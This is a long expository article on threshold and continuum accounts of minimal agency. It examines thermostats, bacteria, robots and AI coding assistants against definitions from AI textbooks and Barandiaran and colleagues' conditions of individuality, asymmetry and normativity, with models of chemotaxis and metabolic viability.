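# Threshold and continuum accounts of minimal agency

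## What it takes to be an agent, and why a line is hard to draw

An agent acts, rather than merely having things happen to it. People are the familiar example, but philosophers, biologists and AI researchers also apply the word to far simpler systems, and they disagree about how simple an agent can be. A *minimal agent* is the simplest kind of system that does something by itself according to goals or norms, whether or not it thinks or feels. On a *threshold account*, a system must meet stated conditions to be an agent at all. On a *continuum account*, a very wide range of systems have some degree of agency, and no line separates agents from non-agents.

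The standard example in these disputes is the thermostat. It compares a room's temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off, so it detects something, responds to it, and can get it wrong. Most people would still hesitate to call it a true agent, according to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026), because it only reacts and has no inner workings with which to evaluate alternatives. A flame regulates nothing in particular, but unlike a thermostat it maintains the conditions for its own activity, because its heat vaporises fuel and draws in air. Hurricanes are similar, and Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), an essay on the current dispute in biology, distinguishes them from living things because a hurricane has no goals.

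*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) asks whether a Khepera, a small wheeled laboratory robot, is an agent just because it can move around an arena. Its clearest case of an agent is a bacterium swimming towards food. The bacterium changes the rotation of its flagella, the filaments that drive it, and its metabolism depends on where it ends up. More recently, *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) calls GitHub Copilot agentic. Copilot is an AI coding assistant that tracks a programmer's work and writes or alters code as the work changes. The paper contrasts it with an analytical tool that runs only when a person starts it.

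These cases are hard even to rank, because the order depends on what is measured. The flame ranks above Copilot in self-maintenance, since Copilot does nothing to keep itself in existence. But Copilot ranks above the bacterium in the range of problems it can handle, and the flame does not rank at all on that measure.

### Definitions that admit too much

The best-known definition of an agent in AI comes from a textbook chapter, *Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995). It covers "anything that can be viewed as perceiving" its surroundings through sensors and as acting on them through effectors, the parts that bring about changes. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that this makes every computer program an agent if the environment is whatever provides input and receives output, sensing is receiving input, and acting is producing output.

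Russell and Norvig accepted such results. They wrote that a clock can be viewed as an inanimate object or as a simple agent, though a "degenerate" one, since nothing that happens outside it affects what it displays. They also treated a calculator's square-root function as a very simple agent, with keystrokes as its percepts. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* uses the calculator in place of the clock and remarks that viewing it as an agent would hardly help anyone understand it. Both editions describe the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. That is sensible for engineers, who want to know when it is useful to describe a design in terms of percepts and actions. But it leaves open whether the clock is an agent, and the phrase "can be viewed as" shifts attention from the clock to its observer.

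Robotics and artificial-life researchers proposed many more definitions of an agent in the 1990s, and Barandiaran and colleagues reviewed several of them. Pattie Maes defined an agent as a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, dynamic environment. Randall Beer's agent has a body, stays engaged with its surroundings over a long period and pursues internal or external goals. A thermostat seems to meet Beer's definition, since the temperature a householder chooses is an external goal. Tim Smithers left out goals and defined agents as systems that initiate and sustain an interaction with their environment as an essential part of their normal functioning, but this leaves unclear what counts as normal. Stuart Kauffman's agent "can act on its own behalf", which seems to include the bacterium and exclude the thermostat, but applying this definition requires already knowing what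 it means for a system to act on its own behalf.

Franklin and Graesser proposed a more careful definition, in which an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. A payroll program does not qualify, because its output does not normally affect its later input and because it runs once and then stays idle until something calls it again. A spell checker that corrects words as the user types might well qualify. Franklin and Graesser conceded that the thermostat, with its one or two senses and single action, does qualify, and they accepted this as a consequence of having a definition.

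Barandiaran and colleagues argue that these definitions rely on words such as "sensing", "action" and "goal", which are no clearer than "agent". Defining an agent as something with goals doesn't help someone decide whether a thermostat is an agent if they can't tell whether it has a goal.

*A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) gives a broader conception, on which a system is an agent if it models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions. Any system with more than one degree of freedom, that is, more than one independent way for its state to vary, can in principle form such a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry mentions the broadest sense before setting it aside. In that sense agency is "virtually everywhere", because things that stand in causal relations act on one another, as acid acts on metal. Nobody in this debate needs to deny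 that there is agency in this sense, but it doesn't distinguish the bacterium from the acid.

A theorist can exclude thermostats from agency by adding a requirement. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theory of AI systems that act on people's behalf, includes an appraisal of significance in its "agenthood minimum". A thermostat holds a setpoint and compares the current temperature with it, but it makes no such appraisal, so under this theory it counts as a delegated system rather than an agent. Most people want that verdict, but someone who draws the line there still has to explain why agency begins with this requirement and not a weaker or stronger one.

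### The cost of each mistake

Overattribution means calling something an agent when it is not one. People do this easily. In a 1944 study, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that viewers described the movements of simple animated shapes in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions.

In biology, the main problem with defining agency loosely is that it leads to bad explanations. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) examined the claim that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither physiological mechanisms nor natural selection can explain, and judged it theoretically unsound. They argue that explaining behaviour by an organism's "agency" is circular and resists further analysis, much as the old appeal to a vital force did. James DiFrisco also told Quanta Magazine that the word takes its meaning from human talk of intentions, deliberation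 and personhood, so applying it to cells suggests mental processes for which there is no evidence. In robotics, the problem is that if the Khepera is already an agent, there seems to be nothing left to build. Barandiaran and colleagues complain that loose definitions hide how difficult an artificial agent would be to make, and they advise researchers not to treat a system that merely optimises a function fixed from outside as a model of agency.

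The opposite mistake is to miss real agents. A report from the John Templeton Foundation (2023) discusses a film of a neutrophil, a type of white blood cell, in what looks like pursuit of its prey. Most modern biologists would deny any need to speak of agency here. The report calls it odd that people who recognise purposes in their own behaviour should rule them out in advance for simpler organisms. If the denial is wrong, real agency goes unstudied. Quanta Magazine's essay gives the example of a hare running from a fox. The hare's genes help to build its nervous system and may make it cautious, but whether it darts left or right depends on what it perceives at that moment and what it has learned. DiFrisco replies that a mechanism operating at several scales can also respond to context. The two sides can agree on everything the hare does and still disagree about whether "agency" adds to the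 explanation.

Watching behaviour more closely will not always stop an observer from crediting a system with too little or too much agency. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* describes a skilled card player with a bad hand, who loses but would probably have won by playing equally well with other cards. An observer who judged only by results would miss the skill, just as one impressed by a steady room temperature might credit the thermostat with too much agency.

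### Lower limit, degree and observer

People who disagree about such cases often conflate three questions: whether agency has a lower limit, whether it varies in degree above that limit, and whether the verdict depends on the observer.

Threshold and continuum accounts disagree mainly about the lower limit of agency. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell holds that all living organisms can act as causes in their own right, but he told Quanta Magazine that he distrusts fixed criteria for sorting things into agents and non-agents, because he does not think agency is "that kind of phenomenon". His caution is compatible with more than one view, since a boundary can have doubtful cases along it and still have clear cases on either side. Franklin and Graesser, for example, held that only mathematical concepts have sharp boundaries and that real-world categories are fuzzy, yet they were still willing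 to say that a payroll program is not an agent.

A property can have a lower limit and still vary in degree. A woman is either pregnant or not, for example, but a pregnancy can be more or less advanced. Barandiaran and colleagues treat agency this way. They set necessary conditions for it, but allow that norms can bind a system more or less strongly and that agents differ in how much of space and time figures in what they do. On their account, *E. coli*, honeybees and humans are all agents, but they differ greatly in this respect. *E. coli* registers only rises and falls in the concentration of a chemical and has no access to its own movement through space. Honeybees, according to one hypothesis the paper cites, find their way back to the hive by restoring an ordered series of retinal snapshots. Humans add abstract, symbolic ideas of space and time.

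Evidence that agency comes in degrees among animals or AI systems does not by itself count against a threshold. A continuum theorist has to show that the degrees continue below every proposed threshold. The word "spectrum" can obscure this. Wissuchek and Zschech describe "agenticness" as a spectrum from passive to autonomous systems, but the levels in their typology begin with "non-agentic", so their scale has a zero point.

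Observer-dependence bears on both of the other questions and takes several forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the philosopher Daniel Dennett the instrumentalist view that ascribing agency and mental states to a system is appropriate when doing so yields successful predictions. This is stricter than Russell and Norvig's "can be viewed as", since predictions can fail. In Quanta Magazine's essay, the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha draws a related distinction between organisms that really are agents and those that merely behave as if they were.

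Whether something counts as an agent can depend on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. Under the test in *Discovering Agents* (2022), a system is an agent if it would adapt its behaviour when its actions came to have different consequences. If someone changed how a heater works, the thermostat already on the wall would go on switching as before, so it is not an agent. But designers who knew of the change would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, the training process is an agent, but the finished program generally is not, because it no longer adapts. Once the analyst has specified what the system includes, the test determines whether it is an agent.

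*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) extends the point to agency in general. It starts from Barandiaran and colleagues' definition and concludes that whether anything, such as a thermostat, satisfies it depends on a reference frame, a set of prior commitments about how to measure the definition's conditions. The paper suggests that this conclusion would hold under other definitions too. If this is right, someone could accept a threshold for agency and still hold that no system passes or fails it independently of a reference frame.

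Barandiaran and colleagues want a notion of agency that does not depend on an observer. They argue that if an agent were a distinct individual only because an observer had marked it off, then the observer, being an agent too, would need another observer, and so on without end. This regress is a good reason to think that some agents must be individuals in their own right, but it does not show that an investigator can measure agency without making choices. They admit that, for one of their own conditions, whoever builds the model must often decide whether a change counts as a system altering its interaction with the environment or as part of the ordinary interplay of variables.

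Whether something counts as an agent can also depend on its environment without depending on anyone's viewpoint. In Franklin and Graesser's example, a robot whose only sensors are visual stops being an agent in a room without light.

### What minimal agency leaves out

Much of the philosophy of action starts from a more demanding idea. On the standard conception, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely connected with acting for a reason. A woman turns on a light because she wants to see and believes that the switch will do it. If this alerts a burglar, she has done that too, though unintentionally. The standard theory explains both through her mental states, and it is doubtful that a bacterium has any. According to the Stanford entry, the theory need not cover all agency and can describe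 one central kind while leaving room for simpler ones. Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that philosophers who begin with intentional action, as is traditional, find it hard to give a positive account of anything more elementary.

Minimal agency does not imply consciousness either. The biologist Sonia Sultan, who argues that organisms are agents, describes their agency as the outcome of physical processes "expressing neither conscious desire nor intentionality". Calling a bacterium a minimal agent therefore does not imply that it feels anything when it swims.

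Moral responsibility requires still more. Harry Frankfurt distinguished persons from other agents by their ability to reflect on their motives and to want some desires rather than others to move them to act. Nobody blames a bacterium for an infection, even if it is a minimal agent. Similarly, showing that a coding assistant is a minimal agent would not settle who should be held responsible for its faulty code.

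### The tradition behind threshold accounts

The main threshold accounts developed from earlier ideas about organisms. Kant described a living thing as self-organising, with parts that produce and sustain one another. In the 1960s, Hans Jonas argued that metabolism gives an organism a goal of its own, to go on existing, because it survives only as long as it keeps metabolising. In the 1970s, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed a theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, in which a living cell is a network of processes that continually makes its own components.

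Barandiaran and colleagues draw on this tradition for their three conditions: a system must distinguish itself from its surroundings, be an active source of its interactions with them, and have norms of its own. They allow that a nonliving system might meet these conditions, while others in the same tradition tie agency more closely to metabolism. Continuum theorists reject the search for a cut-off. The biologist Michael Levin, for example, ranks systems by the kind of intervention, from rewiring to argument, that changes their behaviour most efficiently. Theorists between these camps regard agency as a real feature of some systems but set its lower boundary further down, or accept that it is blurred.

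## The three conditions: individuality, asymmetry and normativity

Barandiaran and colleagues derive their three conditions by asking what must be true of a system that does something by itself according to a goal or norm. The system must be distinct from its environment (*individuality*), it must be the source of its activity (*interactional asymmetry*), and that activity must be able to succeed or fail by the system's own standard (*normativity*). They hold that each condition is necessary for agency and that the three together are sufficient.

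Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde ideally want a definition that someone could apply almost automatically to a set of equations with unlabelled variables to find out where the system ends, what its norms are and whether it is acting. They admit that they have not achieved this, and they present their definition as a proposal that later models and experiments may force them to revise.

### Individuality without an observer

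A container of evenly mixed gas has no distinct parts, so nothing in it can be distinguished as a system from an environment. Where there are distinct parts, an observer can group them in any number of ways, and the problem is to explain why one grouping is an individual and the others are not. A table, a lamp, a pen and a computer make up a "workplace" because someone works there, but nothing about these objects separates them from the rest of the office. Physical forces hold together an atomic nucleus or a planetary system, and mechanical links hold together a clock. Barandiaran and colleagues think that this is still not enough to make something an individual, because what counts as part of the clock depends on somebody's interest in telling the time. In their view, people usually call robots agents because the parts are joined together and the whole does something that a designer finds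 useful.

The argument from an endless regress of observers is meant to show that some individuals must mark themselves off without relying on an observer. It draws on Jonas, who distinguished the identity a thing has of its own from the identity others give it. People can give an artifact an identity only because they themselves persist and remember. If every identity had to be given by someone else, nobody would be in a position to give one. Jonas's candidate for an individual that marks itself off was the living organism, which keeps its form while continually replacing its material. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) repeats this argument to justify the individuality condition.

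The argument works, but it does not fully establish the individuality condition. A robot's identity could come from its designer, and the regress could end there, because the designer is a living organism. To rule the robot out, Barandiaran and colleagues need the further premise that agency is the same kind of thing in the robot as in the designer, so that both must be individuals in the same way. Anyone looking for a single account of what agency is has good reason to accept this premise, but Russell and Norvig would not need to, because they used "agent" as a tool for analysing systems. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* also raises a doubt about the organisms themselves, since it claims that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries.

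The individuality condition concerns what keeps an agent distinct once it exists. An agent can meet it even if its development and evolutionary history depend heavily on other agents.

### Changing the terms of an interaction

Every individual exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, but not every exchange is an action. People say that the sun rises, although the sun isn't performing an action. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore need to explain what makes the agent, rather than its surroundings, the source of what happens. They consider two obvious answers and reject both.

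On one account, an agent is the source of an interaction if it supplies the energy. A cell that pumps ions across its membrane is acting, because it spends energy it has gathered, whereas a cell that bursts because too much water has flowed in is only having something happen to it. Stuart Kauffman developed an account along these lines, as did Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno. But a gliding bird gets most of its power from the wind and contributes only slight movements of its wings. On this account the wind is the source and the bird does nothing, although it may be flying towards a target. The bird's slight movements are what take it to the target, but that explanation relies on a different idea of causation, in which the amount of energy no longer matters.

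The other answer is to check statistically whether changes inside the system regularly come before changes outside it and help to predict them. Such measures usually rely on the assumptions that the statistical pattern stays the same over time and that nonlinear effects are weak, and many real interactions violate both. They also work poorly for single events. Someone who dives off a cliff into the sea and someone who falls off would produce almost identical measurements, because gravity and air resistance dominate both descents apart from a split second at the edge. An investigator with records of many near-identical dives and falls might be able to tell them apart, but a single dive is already an action.

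The bird and the diver both contribute very little, but what they contribute changes how everything else acts on them. Barandiaran and colleagues call this *modulation* and express it in three equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system and E is the state of its environment. The rules F and G give their rates of change, dS/dt and dE/dt. Both rules take both states as inputs, so the system and environment affect each other, and nothing in these two equations makes S the agent rather than E. Q is all the conditions and constraints under which the rules operate, including those inside the system. The conditions that the system can alter are p, and Δp is a change in them. H is the rule by which the system's own state produces that change over a period T. The asymmetry is that there is no matching equation in which E changes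 p.

Before the dive, the conditions in Q include solid ground under the diver's feet. Over a fraction of a second, T, her muscle movements (changes in S) take her off the ground (a change in p). The first two equations then apply under the new conditions, and she falls. If a ledge gives way under someone, the conditions change in much the same way, but the person's own state did not change them. On a flat field, the diver's muscle movements would have produced only a hop, so what counts as an action depends on the circumstances as well as on the agent. The gliding bird also fits, because it changes how the wind acts on it by tilting its wings.

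An agent must modulate its interactions systematically and repeatedly, though not all the time. In an extreme case, it may only be able to break an interaction off. Environments sometimes change the conditions of an interaction too, but Barandiaran and colleagues say this typically happens only by accident. This is hard to make precise, because tides, for example, regularly change the conditions under which a crab feeds. Barandiaran and colleagues suspect that a better account of asymmetry would have to connect it with norms.

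### Standards that come from the system itself

A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual, and her body supplies both the energy and the pattern of her tremor, but nobody regards the tremor as something she does. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, says the same of epileptic attacks. Both lack a goal or norm that the movement serves. Barandiaran and colleagues use "regulation" only for modulation that a system carries out to satisfy a norm, and on their account only regulation is action.

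Norms, unlike laws of nature, can be violated. A planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity, so if it strays from its predicted orbit, the prediction was wrong. A bacterium also obeys the laws of physics, but it can fail to reach food. It is not obvious what makes this a failure, given that every molecule involved did what those laws require.

People supply the standard for a machine. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, call such norms derived. Whether a coffee machine is broken depends on its design and on what its users want from it, and the same machine can be useless for one purpose and good for another.

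The argument for norms that belong to the system itself starts from David Hume's point that a description of how something is cannot establish how it ought to be. Its answer, taken from Kant, is to look at what makes the system's existence possible rather than at what the system happens to do. A rock continues to exist without doing anything, but a cell's parts decay and its reactions have to keep replacing them. Physics does not guarantee that they will, so there is something the cell must do to exist. Its *precariousness* is the fact that its processes would run down if the network that sustains them stopped.

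Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo reject this use of "norm". Drawing on Wittgenstein, they argue that dispositions can explain some living processes better than norms can, and that it is "deeply paradoxical" to attribute norms to creatures that are not social. On their view, it may be enough to say that a bacterium is disposed to swim towards sugar, much as wax is disposed to melt when heated. One possible reply is that wax is still wax after it melts, whereas a bacterium that never reaches food stops existing, and so does its disposition to swim. That difference is real whether or not "norm" is a good name for it, but a norm based on it is a thin one. Barandiaran and Egbert seem to accept this. They say that a norm consists in facts about what would happen to the cell under various conditions and what would have to change for it to survive. On their account, a norm is not a mechanism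 inside the cell and has no effects of its own.

The main rival account bases biological norms on evolution. According to the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a trait is supposed to do whatever natural selection favoured it for doing. Barandiaran and Egbert argue instead that selection favoured the trait because it was already doing something for the organism. On their view, a cell's norms depend on its present organisation and not on its ancestry, so a cell that a chemist assembled yesterday would have norms too.

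Norms need not lie wholly inside the individual. The psychologist Marek McGann, in *Situated Agency* (2014), gives the example of a tailor, whose cutting succeeds or fails partly by the standards of her trade and the fashions of the day. Barandiaran and colleagues can accept this, because they allow that some norms come from society, provided that the individual adopts them and that success or failure makes a difference to the individual.

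### Five verdicts

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to the five cases in the table below. The last involves *chemotaxis*, movement towards or away from a chemical.

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Is there a norm of its own? | Is it an agent here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No, the container sets its limits | No | No | No |
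| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes, it makes and maintains itself, including its membrane | No, the flow happens without the cell's control | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell, for example by balancing its sugar concentration | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes, the body maintains itself | Yes, the body powers and produces the movement | No, the movement serves no norm | No |
| Kitten being warmed by its mother | Yes, it is a self-maintaining organism | No, the mother drives the interaction | Yes, the warmth keeps its temperature within safe limits | No |
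| Bacterium whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism | Yes, it makes and maintains itself, including its membrane | Yes, it powers and produces the movement | Yes, the movement serves its self-maintenance | Yes |

These verdicts apply to particular interactions, not to things in general. The kitten is not an agent while it is being warmed, but it may well be one a minute later when it chases a piece of string. The person with the tremor acts when she reaches for a glass. A patient in surgery is like the kitten being warmed, because the standard of success comes from the patient's body but the surgeon performs the operation.

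The tremor is a good argument for the normativity condition, since it meets the other two conditions and is still not an action. The kitten and osmosis examples support asymmetry in the same way. No example does this for individuality, because the gas fails all three conditions. No example could, because Barandiaran and colleagues regard individuality as a precondition of the other two, since without an individual nothing can be the source of an interaction or have a norm. The support for individuality therefore comes from the regress argument rather than from examples.

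They argue only briefly that the three conditions are sufficient, saying that they find it very hard to conceive of a system that meets all three and is not an agent. Someone who thinks that action requires beliefs and intentions can easily conceive of one, because on that view the bacterium meets all three but is not an agent. This is one reason to take the account as they describe it, as a definition of minimal agency.

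### The definition, applied to a swimming bacterium

The three conditions describe an agent but don't specify what sort of system would meet them. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore add a definition based on an organisation from which all three follow. In short, an agent is an autonomous system that can regulate its interaction with its environment according to norms set by its own *viability conditions*, the limits within which it can continue to exist. In full, a system S is an agent for a particular coupling C with an environment E if and only if S is an open autonomous system in E and S modulates C adaptively. A coupling is an interaction in which each side affects the other, and an open system exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings. Five clauses explain the rest of the definition.

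**The system is a network of interdependent processes (1.1).** Every process in the network depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and any process cut off from the network would tend to run down. Barandiaran illustrates this with a simple protocell, a hypothetical forerunner of living cells. Substance A turns into B and some waste. B turns into C and a molecule that helps to form a membrane. C combines with food to make two units of A, and the cycle repeats inside the membrane. If any of these reactions stops, the others run out of material. A bacterium's metabolism is a far larger network of this kind, whose products include the enzymes, the membrane and the flagella. The clause also determines what belongs to the bacterium. Sugar drifting through the water supports the metabolism, but it would go on drifting if the bacterium died, so it is not part of the network.

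**The environment is everything outside the network that can affect it and is affected by it (1.2).** For the bacterium, this includes the sugar it absorbs and the water into which it releases waste. A chemical that has no effect on the cell is not part of its environment in this sense, even if it is in the same drop of water.

**The system determines which conditions it depends on, and those conditions depend on the environment (1.3).** The bacterium's metabolism determines which sugars it can use and how fast it needs them, but whether they are available depends on the pond. The norms come from this dependence together with the network's precariousness. A sugar level that is too low for one species may be enough for another.

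**The system alters the constraints on the coupling (2.1).** *E. coli* "runs" in a fairly straight line when its flagella turn counter-clockwise. When they briefly turn clockwise, it "tumbles" and ends up facing in a more or less random direction. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) describes how a signalling system compares present concentrations of an attractant with past ones, so that the bacterium runs while the concentration is rising and tumbles otherwise. By changing the rotation of its flagella, the bacterium changes which concentrations it will meet next. A current could also carry it to new concentrations, but the bacterium would not have caused that change.

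**The alteration helps maintain some of the processes that make up the system (2.2).** The bacterium keeps swimming in the same direction while the sugar concentration is rising, so it tends to end up where there is more sugar. The sugar feeds the metabolism that builds and powers the flagella.

Barandiaran grants a tornado a rudimentary kind of self-maintaining identity, because the pattern of moving air helps to keep itself going. But when the temperature or pressure changes, the tornado cannot counteract the change and disappears, so it does not meet the clauses on modulation.

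Taken literally, the clause about maintenance implies that a bacterium is not an agent while it swims the wrong way, because it is not then helping to maintain itself. Yet the normativity condition was supposed to allow for agents that fail. The short version of the definition avoids this problem because it requires only that the system be *capable* of adaptive regulation. Di Paolo's earlier definition of *adaptivity*, which Barandiaran and Egbert quote, also describes a capacity, and adds that the system must respond to a tendency towards the limits of its viability before it crosses them.

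Barandiaran and colleagues also require, in a footnote, that the system as a whole do the regulating. A subsystem that follows a fixed rule regardless of the rest of the system's state would be more like an external constraint, and it could not be sensitive to norms that arise from the whole. This is presumably why their table specifies chemotaxis that depends on metabolism. The requirement also makes the bacterium a less secure example than it first appears.

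In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot metabolise, but not towards some that it can. He also described mutants that could still metabolise certain attractants but no longer swam towards them. He concluded that metabolising a chemical is neither necessary nor sufficient for chemotaxis towards it. For decades most researchers assumed that metabolism builds the sensors and motors but does not otherwise affect how the bacterium swims from moment to moment. If they were right, *E. coli* relies on the kind of subsystem that the footnote rules out.

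The later evidence is more favourable. Egbert and colleagues describe findings that another bacterium, *Azospirillum brasilense*, stops swimming towards an attractant when experimenters prevent it from metabolising that attractant, but still swims towards others. *E. coli* swims towards oxygen only if it can use the oxygen, and other researchers have seen it swim towards glycerol, a food that did not attract it in Adler's experiments. Egbert and colleagues also simulated bacteria that had no sensors. The more of a certain metabolic product a simulated bacterium contained, the more likely it was to tumble, so well-fed bacteria stayed roughly where they were and hungry ones wandered. The bacteria gathered around food, and they left one food source after the researchers added a chemical that made it unusable. The simulation shows that metabolism could guide swimming directly, though it does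 not show how real bacteria work. In further simulations, Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, found that simple forms of either mechanism fail to prolong survival in some situations, and he cites experimental evidence that *E. coli* has both.

On this account, the bacterium is a clear case of agency to the extent that the state of its metabolism affects how it swims. Barandiaran and Egbert point out that a system can also follow a norm "blindly", when the processes that set the norm don't influence its behaviour, and they ask whether such a system is an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues raise the same question about reflexes and leave it open.

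### A store that runs down

A small calculation, invented here purely as an illustration, shows how viability conditions can give rise to a norm. Suppose that a cell needs a store, m, of some substance in order to keep rebuilding itself. The store grows in proportion to the level of nutrient around the cell, c, and shrinks in proportion to its own size:

dm/dt = 0.05c − 0.1m

Suppose also that the cell dies if m falls below 1. Gains equal losses when m = 0.5c, so the store settles at that level. It settles at 1.5 where c is 3, at 1 where c is 2, and at 0.6 where c is 1.2. The cell can survive in the long run only where c is at least 2.

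Suppose the cell has a store of 1.5 when the nutrient level around it drops to 1.2. It is in no immediate danger, but after t units of time the store will be 0.6 + 0.9e^(−0.1t), which reaches 1 after about eight units. Before then the cell has to get to a place where c is at least 2. It succeeds if it swims there in time, and fails if it swims the wrong way or stays put. The equation holds in every case, so failing does not break any law.

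The weak point of the illustration is that the limit of 1 is simply an assumption. Nothing special happens in the equation at that value. If the nutrient came back, a store of 0.9 would recover just as smoothly as a store of 1.1. Barandiaran and Egbert criticise earlier models for imposing limits from outside in this way, and they built one in which the limits come from the chemistry. In their model, A stands for all the substances in a metabolism that produces itself, and F stands for food. A turns food into more A, some of that reaction runs backwards, and A also decays:

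d[A]/dt = −k_b[A]³/6 + k_f[F][A]²/2 − k_d[A]

The square brackets mean concentrations. The rate constants k_b, k_f and k_d, for the backward reaction, the forward reaction and decay, are 0.45, 1 and 1. Production depends on the square of [A], so when there is little A, production is very slow and decay exceeds it. With [F] fixed at 1.4, [A] moves towards a stable level of 7.57 if it starts above a threshold of about 1.76, and falls to zero if it starts below. If [F] stays below about 1.09, the metabolism dies out whatever the initial [A]. These limits follow from the reactions, although the researchers chose the constants.

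The model also includes degrees of danger. In the *viable* region, the cell will survive if conditions stay as they are. In the *precarious* region, it will die unless the food supply improves, and in the *terminal* region, it is still alive but no improvement can save it. For each precarious state, Barandiaran and Egbert calculate the smallest steady increase in food that would save the cell. Behaviour follows the norm if it increases the food available to the cell, even if the increase is too small to save it. They can therefore describe a cell as failing without denying that it is acting. In their simulations of swimming cells, one cell survived despite two wrong turns, while another was heading the right way but ran out of time and died. They do not present these cells as complete agents. A single self-producing reaction may be too little for individuality, and a cell that reacts directly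 to the food level is arguably under the control of its environment, so it may also lack asymmetry.

The simpler equation can describe a robot equally well if m is the charge in its battery and c is the brightness of the light on its solar panel. If its motors need a charge of at least 1, the robot can keep moving only where the brightness is at least 2. If it has a charge of 1.5 when the brightness drops to 1.2, it has about eight units of time to find brighter light. An engineer could make the robot run and tumble like *E. coli*. Someone who saw only a record of m, c and the path travelled could not tell whether it came from the robot or the cell.

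When the cell's store runs out, the reactions that make its enzymes, membrane and flagella stop, and the cell falls apart. When the robot's battery runs out, its frame, wiring, motors and program remain, and its owner can recharge it a year later, because the charge powers those parts but does not produce them. Barandiaran classes robots with rocks and crystals as conservative structures, which last without having to do anything, and he notes that robots depend on people for their design and continued existence. The robot may modulate its interaction with the light, but the battery is not part of a network of processes that constitutes the robot and keeps it in existence, so the minimum charge matters to whoever wants the robot to move.

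None of this depends on what the robot is made of, and Barandiaran and colleagues do not require the network to be a metabolism. If the robot's parts decayed quickly and it used its charge to keep rebuilding them, including the battery and the solar panel, a flat battery would destroy the robot instead of just stopping it. The charge could still obey the same equation, but the robot would now have a norm of its own, and moving towards the light could count as an action.

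## Must an agent be alive?

Defenders of a threshold agree that an agent must sustain itself, but they disagree about what it has to sustain. Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio take the stricter view in a 2015 book on biological autonomy, arguing that agency depends on metabolism. An agent makes and repairs its own material parts, and it acts in ways that let it continue to do so. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Egbert also start from the living cell, but they allow other self-sustaining networks to count, above all habits, and so leave room for an agent that is not alive.

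The stricter view has a physical motivation. Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno argued in 2000 that a system is autonomous only if it manages the energy and matter flowing through it, using them to build itself and to control its exchanges with its surroundings. In Barandiaran's example, a whispered word carrying about a billionth of a joule can set millions of people travelling to another country, while pushing the same bodies there from outside would take between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵ joules. A detonator also releases a great deal of energy in response to a weak signal, so this gap alone does not distinguish agents. But the explosion destroys the detonator, whereas a living thing uses some of the energy it releases to rebuild the structures that control the release. The stricter view builds on this process, which Stuart Kauffman calls a work–constraint cycle.

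### How a cell's parts maintain one another

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, give this idea a precise form. They distinguish processes, in which things change or get used up, from constraints, which shape a process and come out of it unchanged. A slope, for example, is a constraint on a ball rolling down it. In their definition, C is a constraint on a process that turns A into B, at a time scale τ, if and only if:

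1. at that time scale, the process has a different effect on B under the influence of C than it has without C; and
2. the features of C that make this difference stay the same throughout the process, at the same time scale.

An enzyme meets both conditions. Lactase speeds up the digestion of lactose, and although it briefly binds to the lactose, it has returned to its initial state by the end of the reaction. It adds no energy or matter and only gives the reaction an easier path. Without an enzyme, a reaction of this kind might take centuries. The cell's membrane is also a constraint, since its pumps and channels control what enters and leaves. The time scale matters because enzymes eventually break down and membranes need repair, so neither would meet the second condition over a long enough period.

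Constraints wear out and must be replaced, and in a cell other constraints control the replacement. Ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins, build an enzyme by following a strand of messenger RNA, without using up the ribosomes or the RNA. The enzyme therefore depends on both. A simplified account of a swimming bacterium might include the following dependences.

| Part | What it controls | What it depends on |
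|---|---|---|
| Enzymes | The speed of the cell's reactions, including those that make membrane molecules | Ribosomes, which assemble them |
| Ribosomes | The assembly of proteins | Enzymes, which help to make their components |
| Membrane | The flow of food and waste | Enzymes, which help to make its molecules |
| Flagellum | The conversion of chemical energy into swimming | Ribosomes, which assemble its proteins |

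In *closure of constraints*, such dependences form a circle. A set of constraints is closed if each member depends directly on at least one other member, at least one other member depends on it, and the set cannot be split into two closed sets. One constraint depends directly on another if no later process in its production determines the relevant feature instead. In cells with a nucleus, for example, other proteins help a newly assembled enzyme take its working shape. The enzyme depends directly on those proteins for its shape and only indirectly on the messenger RNA, but the number of copies the cell makes depends directly on the RNA.

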